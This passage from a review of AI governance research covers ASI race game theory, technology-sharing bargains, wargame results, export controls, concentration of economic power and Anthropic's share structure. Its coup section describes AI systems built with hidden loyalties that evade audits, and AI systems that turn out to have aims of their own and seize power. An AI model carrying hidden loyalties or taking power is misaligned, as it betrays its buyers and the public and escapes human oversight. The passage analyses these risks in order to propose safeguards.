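A state building artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid provoking an attack if its rival did not understand what ASI could do, but then the rival would not be racing to build it either. The project would probably be hard to hide because ASI is likely to need enormous data centres. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win the race, but it would then have to be close behind, and the leader could not slow down for safety without risking being overtaken. Better security may make it harder for the rival to keep up by spying, but a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

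Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, and their conclusion applies only to governments that share the two assumptions. A government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces gradually can want to stay ahead without believing in a decisive advantage. Its companies might still develop ASI through ordinary commercial competition.

### If the rival races anyway

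One objection is that a state's restraint does not stop another state from building ASI. Katzke and Futerman respond that the race is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each state wants to race only if it expects the other to. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with State 1's first in each cell.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
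| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 1 thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends on the payoffs. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, because the loser would be at the winner's mercy, a state needs to be 58% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If a state that races alone expects 8 instead of 2, because it thinks it could control ASI and avoid a war, it needs to be 33% confident. If it expects more than 10 from racing alone, it prefers to race whatever its rival does, and if both states think this way, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

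In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It considers China building ASI just as bad, and sees a 20% chance of that happening if it stops, so going ahead looks safer. If going ahead also brought a 15% chance of war, the total chance of disaster would rise to 23.5%, and stopping would look safer. The case against racing depends on governments believing in these dangers, and a government that thinks ASI is easy to control may not believe in them.

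If the rival is certain to race, racing has a payoff of 1 in the table, compared with 0 for holding back. The argument therefore supports seeking an agreement more than it supports holding back alone.

An agreement requires inspections that prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this conflict between inspection and secrecy the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman expect controls on AI in general to fail because its civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart, but they think an ASI project would be recognisable by its massive data centres. This is less convincing when companies build huge data centres for commercial models. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much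 less computing power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People would keep access to current, safe applications.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A state may be more willing to hold back if it gets something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building weapons.

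In the model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, and one state starts ahead. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. One of the discoveries will eventually lead to transformative AI, but nobody knows which. The first state to develop transformative AI gains in every later period, while the other loses.

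Ordinary discoveries are also valuable in the meantime. The states split the value of those they both have, and the leader keeps the full value of any extra ones. If each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, a leader with five earns 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.15 per period and a laggard with three earns 3 × 0.45 = 1.35, before research costs.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both also suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the agreement, cooperation ends permanently.

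### Why the gap decides whether a bargain exists

Each state compares the bargain with what it could expect from a race. A laggard close behind does not want to give up its good chance of winning, while a leader far ahead has less reason to share because it will probably win anyway. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

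| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 | Willing to hold back | Willing to share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Willing to hold back | Refuses to share | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If these discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain. If they are worth too much, no gap makes a bargain possible.

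Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If the harm from losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard in this example would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse to share at any gap because it has less to fear from a race.

Instead of sharing its discoveries, the leader could pay the laggard not to race, but such a deal may collapse. As the leader continues its research alone, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point. The leader then has reason to stop paying even earlier, and so on, until neither side will agree to the deal. Sharing discoveries avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. In other cases, payment works but sharing does not.

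### When states cannot verify compliance

In some of the models described earlier, knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous. In Stafford and Trager's model, information can help because it lets each state detect and punish a breach. They examine two situations in which one side can cheat undetected.

A laggard might do secret research while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the cheating. Secret research is sometimes still worthwhile, and a leader that expects it will refuse to share. The bargain can hold if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or damaging, because the laggard then expects to lose more from secret research than it gains.

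A leader might instead hide its discoveries. The laggard then can't ask it to share one each time it makes a new one, so the states agree on a fixed schedule for sharing. If the leader finds nothing for several periods, it may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell this bad luck from cheating, so the agreement can collapse even if the leader is honest. Such agreements are still possible if the chance and value of each discovery are in a middle range and few discoveries are likely to lead to transformative AI.

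Neither case allows both states to cheat in secret, which would be a harder test. The model also counts only the two rivals' welfare. Stafford and Trager note that for the most dangerous technologies, banning some research entirely may be better for humanity than a bargain that lets the leader continue.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into states that had them and states that did not, and the final text of 1968 also promised them civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 have the capability to develop them.

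The treaty is only one reason for this restraint, since many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Some research finds that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This danger may be greater with AI, because a general-purpose model that a leader shares for civilian use may also have military uses.

### What happened in 43 role-played races

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how players behaved in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race for "radically transformative AI", their term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play in total. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams that represented the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

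Each turn represented two years. In each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, and it could keep either choice secret. After all the teams had committed to their choices, the facilitator decided the results using judgement, dice and scores for the teams' military, cyber and political power. If a team built radically transformative AI, a final dice roll usually helped determine whether it was safe.

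The facilitators identified 12 groups of recurring events, including the following.

- Teams very often stole AI models or research secrets. Some players discovered late in the game that poor security had wasted all their earlier work.
- Companies usually sided with their own government. Chinese companies and the Chinese government often acted as a single team.
- Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves near the end of the race. No team delayed its final system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.
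- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. Usually at least one team then broke it.

In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The invasions slowed AI development but did not stop it. The best outcomes usually involved cooperation between states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend building trust over years and including rigorous verification in any treaty.

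Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks by runners-up as evidence that a race could lead to war. The broken agreements are a problem for their proposed solution, since players often cheated even when a race might have ended in disaster for everyone.

We cannot infer from these patterns how likely such events are in reality, partly because the rules encouraged some of them. The designers deliberately made companies outpace any government that did not act early, so the finding that governments reacted too slowly is partly a result of the game's design. States could also win by accumulating military or cyber power, so if a third of games included an invasion of Taiwan, that figure reflects the rules as well as the players' judgement.

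The players were not representative of leaders. Most games took place in Britain, continental Europe or the United States, so the players who represented China were mostly Western. The facilitators found that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risk, but this shows how these players imagined Chinese leaders would act. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk.

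The records are also incomplete. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They identified the patterns by discussing their memories and notes. They had shared lessons between games, so their impressions were not independent.

### How chokepoints turn supply into state power

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. Akimitsu traces the underlying idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a state can turn another country's dependence on trade into political power. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a state that controls a central point in a network can do this by cutting off its adversaries or by gathering information from what passes through. An export licence can serve both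 purposes if applicants have to name the buyer and the product's intended use.

The US rule on exports of advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that US chip controls have so far helped Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers such as ASML and TSMC.

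Chokepoints can weaken over time. Akimitsu found that mineral reserves are less concentrated than refining wherever data on reserves exist, so China's dominance in minerals comes largely from having built refineries, which other countries could also build. Suppose a ban costs the exporting country $10 billion a year in lost sales, and the target country needs five years to develop a substitute. The exporter loses $50 billion in sales for a five-year advantage, then faces a new competitor and can no longer threaten to cut off supply.

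### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's list of export restrictions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would be restricted, which allows exports under certain conditions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

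The draft distinguishes transferring technology from letting foreigners use it. A Chinese company would face restrictions if it deployed a model containing controlled technology on servers abroad, but foreign customers could still use the model through a website or app. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) adds that AI technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the ministries decided on the final rules. Public consultation ended on 15 November.

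These draft controls would probably give China less power over other countries than chip controls give the US. Foreign customers can switch to American models or keep using Chinese models that are already public. China could do more damage by cutting off gallium, which has almost no other source. The controls may matter more for future models, because they would let the government decide which advances reach competitors abroad.

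China's commerce ministry says that the changes are routine and do not target any country, and that one aim is to prevent misuse, such as AI-generated malicious software. But China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a senior vice president at the Asia Society Policy Institute, warned that the United States may soon retaliate. The proposal came soon after the two countries agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods. In September they had also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

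Export controls could also help the two sides reach an agreement. Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as a form of technology sharing, so a government could offer to relax its controls in return for restraint. That offer becomes less valuable to a laggard as it finds substitutes for the restricted products.

### When governments bend companies to their own ends

The reverse of regulatory capture occurs when a government uses its power over companies to serve its own ends at the public's expense. As with capture, a critic would have to show both that the public was harmed and that this influence caused the harm. A rule that protects the public is not an example just because companies dislike it.

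A government can put pressure on a company without passing a new law. Suppose a developer would lose $200 million in sales if customers learned that it was helping the government to monitor critics. If officials can refuse it an export licence worth $1 billion, the developer still has a financial reason to help. Officials' discretion over licences also encourages ordinary regulatory capture, because it gives companies more reason to lobby. Clear rules and a right to appeal would reduce both dangers but would give officials less flexibility.

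China's government already has considerable influence over where its companies' technology goes. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. On 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. People outside China could already use DeepSeek's models, and possibly MiniMax's. These events show that companies need official cooperation, but they do not show that the government has harmed the public.

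The US government showed similar power in June 2026, when it used export controls to end public access to two of Anthropic's models. This was ordinary safety regulation if the models were too dangerous to release, but closer to the reverse of regulatory capture if officials wanted to punish Anthropic or help a competitor. To find out which, investigators could check whether officials treated other companies' models with similar abilities the same way, and whether they lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had fixed any problems.

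Governments and AI companies often influence each other. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, US companies sometimes agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policies. When the US government partnered with AI companies, the companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced system, while the government provided military protection.

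Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments study nationalisation early, with ample safeguards, so they do not have to attempt it in a hurry. Public ownership could remove the profit motive for cutting corners on safety, but the military motive would remain. The government would also be both developer and overseer, so courts, legislators or independent inspectors would need enough access and authority to stop an unsafe project that the government wanted to finish.

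## How economic advantage could become political control

Nationalisation would immediately put economic and political power over AI in the same hands. A private company would first have to convert its commercial success into power over people who never chose to deal with it. It might buy political protection, outgrow every rival, or give a small group the means to seize the state. Most people could also lose influence without anyone deliberately taking it from them, if governments and firms no longer needed them.

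### The loop between market power and political power

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argued that a firm with market power can use its profits to gain political influence, and has good reason to, because that influence protects its market position and future profits. Those profits then pay for more influence. Zingales called this a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

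When a firm spends profit on political influence and that influence raises its profit, the profit can level off or keep growing, depending on how much the spending brings in. Suppose a firm makes $10 billion a year from its market position alone and spends 5% of each year's profit on influence. If each dollar spent on influence brings in $4 of extra profit the following year, annual profit rises to $12 billion, then $12.4 billion, and levels off at $12.5 billion. If each dollar brings in $24, profit rises to $22 billion, then $36.4 billion, and keeps growing. The dividing line is a return of $20, where the 5 cents spent from each dollar of profit brings in one extra dollar the next year.

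The return on lobbying probably falls as spending rises, because rivals hire lobbyists too and voters may turn against a firm that visibly buys favours. But even if the gains level off, the firm still has profits it did not earn from customers. Akimitsu, citing Zingales, explains that concentrated supplies of chips and minerals matter even if prices stay low, because durable economic power tends to entrench itself.

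A large market share does not automatically bring political power. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, but governments decide where it may sell them. AIER, an American research institute that favours free markets, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of government control. A government can gain control of companies in practice without owning them, and badly aligned incentives are enough to cause this. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much of this power officials have.

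### Why a democratic reform may change little

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models what happens when a reform, such as new voting rights, gives citizens more formal power. An elite that loses formal power has a reason to invest in informal power, for example through lobbying, bribery or private force, and this may partly or completely offset the reform. The result can be "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the elite.

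In a simplified example of a complete offset, an elite has 30 units of informal influence, citizens have 20 units of formal power, and policy depends only on the difference of 10. The elite stopped there because one more unit of influence would have cost more than it was worth. A reform then gives citizens another 15 units of power. If influence still costs the same per unit, the elite's best difference is still 10, so it buys 15 more units. The elite spends more money, but policy doesn't change and citizens are no better off.

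An elite can only partly offset a reform by buying influence if influence becomes more expensive as it buys more. For AI policy, this suggests that a new regulator or a stricter competition law may achieve little while companies can cheaply buy enough influence to get around it. Reforms that make influence more expensive, such as limits on officials' later jobs in industry, are harder to offset. The theory also implies that cancelled elections are a poor warning sign of elite control, because an elite that can get its way under democracy has no need to abolish it.

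### How a lead can widen

Money buys more influence when one side has far more of it, so it matters whether AI would widen economic leads. Ordinary exponential growth does not widen relative leads. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one starts twice as large, it stays twice as large.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy became larger. Today an economy cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do most work, an economy could spend its output on chips and machines that do the work of extra workers, and these would produce more output to spend. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth much, and calls its own conclusions tentative.

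In its illustration, an economy of size Y grows at a rate proportional to Y². An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k sets the pace of growth. With k = 1 and starting sizes of 1 and 0.5, the larger economy's lead changes as follows.

| Time | Leader | Laggard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 to 1 |
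| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 to 1 |

Both sides follow the same rule. The laggard never shrinks, but it falls behind because the leader's percentage growth rate is always higher and rises faster. The formula makes the leader infinitely large at time 1, so it can only describe a period before some shortage slows growth. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, states the same reservation about its own model in a 2026 technical note. Feedback between output and machines could greatly accelerate growth, but how much depends on investment, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

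For AI developers, the equivalent is the intelligence feedback loop described earlier, in which a better model speeds up research on the next one.

### Trade, supplies and copying

The table treats each economy as self-contained. Countries that trade can draw on each other's goods and inventions, so Forethought argues that they should count as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world formed a trading bloc without it, the bloc's economy would start three times as large as the US economy and, under the same formula, would be 21 times as large by time 1.2.

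A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought considers this possible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise here applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, since a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

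No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips alone require suppliers in many countries. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with 60% of world output would then still have 60%, but only because every country loses the same proportion. If the leading country lost two thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, its lead of 60 to 40 would disappear, leaving both sides with 20. The leader might avoid such a shock by separating its economy gradually, or by using the threat of separation to negotiate favourable terms.

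Forethought finds copying the most convincing obstacle. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy a product and take it apart, hire or spy on people who know how it works, or train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use. American developers would also compete to sell their services abroad. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories, which would put the robots in Germany regardless of who earned the profit.

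In an economy whose growth rate keeps rising, a laggard that copies everything the leader does after a fixed delay may still fall further behind. If the delay is 0.1 units of time, then at time 0.9 the leader is at 10 and the laggard at 5, a ratio of 2 to 1. At time 0.99, the leader is at 100 and the laggard at about 9, a ratio of 11 to 1. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. To keep up when the growth rate is rising, the laggard has to copy faster and faster.

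It is hard to predict whether rivals would copy a leading company's AI faster than before. A company whose AI systems did nearly all its research would have fewer employees who could leak secrets. But software progress might slow while companies still needed years to build new factories and power stations, which could give rivals time to obtain equally good AI.

Growth can also speed up at different times in different countries without anyone blocking trade. In Coefficient Giving's model, automation pays once a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person. A person's cost per task is their hourly wage divided by the number of tasks they complete in an hour. If a worker earns $40 an hour and completes 10 tasks, each costs $4. If a worker in a poorer country earns $6 an hour and completes 3 tasks, each costs $2. A machine that costs $8 per task today, and half as much every two years, replaces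 the first worker after two years and the second after four. Low wages therefore protect jobs in the poorer country for longer but delay the faster growth that automation brings.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep others from copying it. It thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls. Members might hesitate, because a majority of the bloc could later outgrow the minority in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might reassure them.

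The lead might not last either, since other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. The leader could prevent that by claiming new resources first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled energy collection in space could make its lead permanent.

### Could one company outgrow everyone?

Forethought thinks it unlikely but plausible that a single company could produce more than half of world output. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also have to hold off competition authorities, perhaps by making the government depend on its services, which would be an extreme case of Zingales's loop.

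The company would need factories, vehicles and machines for production, as well as AI. The world has about $400 trillion of this physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and then used AI and robots to double that amount nine times, it would have $512 trillion. Forethought supposes that the monopoly lasts nine months after the company acquires its first trillion, so the capital would have to double every month.

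The paper itself estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It later judged faster doubling more plausible because the company would by then have AI well beyond the human level. Even the initial $1 trillion exceeds the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend over many years. A company has one advantage over a country, since its managers can refuse sales that would help rivals copy its technology. But the plan fails if the government intervenes at any point during those months, and it would have strong security reasons to do so.

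### Seizing power with the help of AI

A small group could take over a single state without controlling most of the world's output. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI more capable than people could help such a group, even in an established democracy. They identify three changes that each remove an existing protection.

| What changes | Protection that disappears | Safeguards they propose |
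|---|---|---|
| AI systems replace soldiers and officials and answer to one leader | Enough people can refuse an unlawful order | Principles for how governments may use advanced AI |
| AI systems have a hidden loyalty that tests fail to reveal | The state can inspect a system before relying on it | Audits for hidden loyalties, and purchases from several independent suppliers |
| A few people have exclusive access to the strongest models | Opponents have comparable abilities | Shared access to the models, and closer oversight of AI developers |

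Every ruler has depended on other people's cooperation. A coup needs soldiers who will follow the plotters and officials who will keep the state running afterwards, and it fails if too many refuse. Replacing those people with obedient AI systems would mainly help someone who already holds high office, because a president or general has lawful authority over state institutions but cannot count on everyone in them to obey.

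The head of an AI company has no army, but could gain power through hidden loyalties in the AI systems the company sells. Developers control how they train a system, so a few insiders might make it serve them while it appeared to serve its buyer. Market concentration has a direct political effect here, because a disloyal supplier compromises all of a state's systems if it is the only supplier, but a quarter of them if the state divides its purchases equally among four.

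People in a company or government with exclusive access to the strongest AI models could use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Their power could grow gradually, so that by the time they acted openly, few institutions would be able to stop them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by AI itself. It warns against assuming that getting AI to do what its makers intend would also prevent people from using it to take over. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best models available to many parties within and across those countries.

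Plotters who replaced a loyal army with AI systems would also have to trust those systems, because nobody would be left to restrain the systems if they turned out to have aims of their own. That risk may deter careful plotters, but a reckless one could inadvertently hand power to the systems.

A group that seized the state could then use it to gain a decisive economic advantage. Forethought expects American companies and voters to resist cutting the country off from profitable trade, but such a group could overrule them, block exports of technology and try to outgrow the rest of the world.

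### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise without a plot or a sudden leap in AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

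AI could weaken the influence people have as workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. Most people depend on their earnings to spend, so if companies replaced workers with AI, those workers would lose their bargaining power and then much of their power as customers.

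Governments would face different incentives too. If a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20% from taxes on AI profits, a strike by half the workforce costs it 40% of its revenue. If the proportions are reversed, the same strike costs it 10%. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a state funded mainly by AI would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

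Competition pushes companies to reduce human supervision, because a company that insists on it loses business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon replace, so the supply of capable workers falls before automation is complete. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

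People might remain comfortable while this happened. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans have plenty of money from investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain even necessities, because AI systems can use land, energy and raw materials more profitably and bid up their prices.

The safeguards against a coup do little to stop people from losing influence in this way. Sharing the best models among many companies prevents any one group from monopolising them, but it also lets every company replace its workers and leaves each with rivals that may do so first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost and protecting what remains, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss.

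Kulveit and colleagues' argument underrates law and habit, at least in the short run. Pensioners do little paid work and pay less tax than they did when employed, yet they vote and politicians court them. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its state rich. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both examples come from societies that still depend on most of their people, and that nobody has observed one that does not. But then no historical case directly tests their prediction either. They identify an incentive that would change but do not show how quickly institutions would respond.

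### Who controls Anthropic

Ownership rules could limit what a company's leaders do with the power that AI gives them. Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 set out an unusual division of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
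| A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires them | Same as class A |

According to the filing, public investors generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote. The founders decide by majority how to cast their joint share of the votes, so four founders who agree can settle most shareholder votes. If there is no majority, the joint share is cast in the same proportions as the public's votes. The joint share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the holding company.

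The seven founders' control of Anthropic does not depend on how much of it they own. Each has about 240 million class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of the company together. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still hold 50.1% of the votes.

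The trust is the main formal check on the founders. It has five seats, one vacant at the time of the filing, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Because trustees elect most of the board, they could in principle choose directors who would stand up to the founders. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough founders have left. He also considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

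The arrangement protects Anthropic much better against investors than against its founders. Shareholders who wanted faster releases and higher profits could not vote out the people who resisted, but they also could not remove founders who abused their position. Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Unlike control of a social network, however, control of an AI company brings control of systems that might replace a government's staff.

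Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with the public good, a duty that is hard to enforce. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains that such a company's directors may have grounds to refuse a buyer they distrust, even one offering far more than the company seems to be worth, while an ordinary company's directors might have to accept. That could prevent someone from simply buying control of a powerful AI system. But experts told AP that Anthropic's filing gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

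### Models that stay inside the company

Share votes and board elections happen at most a few times a year, while employees use AI models every day. Outsiders know least about the models a company has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first and never to release some of them.

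A company has two reasons to hold back its best model. The model can do the work of scarce AI researchers, so keeping it private may help the company build the next model sooner and widen its lead. Secrecy also makes the model harder for rivals to copy, and in the growth argument a leader has to prevent copying to stay ahead. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic, in its filing, puts AI that improves AI at the centre of its business plan and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

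Stix and colleagues describe how rapid progress inside a company could allow a few people to gather power without anyone outside noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Customers, journalists and regulators often learn what a model can do by using it. They cannot do this with an internal model, which may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version the company sells.

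They recommend several overlapping measures for companies:

- Written rules on who may use an advanced internal model and for what, with different levels of access.
- A team that monitors internal use and a separate board that supervises decisions about it.
- Reports to selected officials on the model's abilities and safety tests before internal use begins.
- Emergency plans drawn up with governments.

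An access rule would make it harder for an executive to use a model secretly, especially if several people had to approve unusual requests and the records went to someone the executive could not dismiss. Its weakness is that these people would be inside the company. The internal teams and board committees in the September 2026 accord have the same weakness, although the accord also requires an external auditor.

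Binding rules may need less new law than it seems. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly include internal use. Regulators or courts would still have to adopt that reading and then obtain information that only the company has. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their internal models, so they describe an opportunity for abuse but offer no evidence that anyone has taken it.

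### How strongly other institutions would resist

A would-be ruler with a powerful AI model still faces rivals, courts, armed forces and voters. Theoretical models in this field cover how AI might weaken each of them in much more detail than how strong they would remain. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. Acemoglu and Robinson show that informal power can offset a reform, but their theory doesn't include an estimate of how much informal power an AI company could buy.

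Rivals are the easiest to assess, and they are currently strong. The earlier figures on revenue and open-weight models suggest that no developer has yet held the lasting lead that exclusive access requires. That could change if a company automated its research and kept the results to itself.

Courts and elections work slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the four years between US presidential elections would bring 40 years' worth of new technology, and a five-year competition case would span 50 years' worth. Institutions could use AI to work faster, but laws often fix their timetables, and people still need time to deliberate.

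The combined resistance of these institutions depends on whether they could fail for the same reason. If a plot had to overcome four of them and had an even chance against each, it would succeed about 6% of the time if the outcomes were independent. If all four relied on the same AI supplier, and the plot had an even chance of corrupting that supplier, it could succeed 50% of the time. Both figures are illustrative, but the gap between them is a reason for courts, armies and election authorities to avoid depending on one company. Researchers could start to estimate the real risk by recording which AI systems each institution uses, who can change those systems, and whether the institution could still function without them.

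## How these models differ from analysis of catastrophe

Most of the models described so far are institutional, meaning that they start from the incentives of companies, regulators or governments and predict what those organisations will do. Catastrophe-focused analysis starts from a disaster and works back to its possible causes. The two approaches often concern the same companies but can lead to opposite advice. A researcher who mainly fears accidents may want careless rivals to merge, while one who mainly fears a seizure of power may want to keep them apart.

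| Point of comparison | Institutional models | Catastrophe-focused analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What will developers, regulators and governments do, given their incentives? | What could lead to a specified disaster, and why would safeguards fail to stop it? |
| Unit of analysis | A player, a market or an agency | A path from an initial failure to a final outcome |
| Time scale | One round of a game to several years of competition | As long as it takes for a loss to become permanent |
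| What counts as harm | High prices, unsafe products, biased rules, unaccountable power | Mass death, collapse, permanent loss of human influence |
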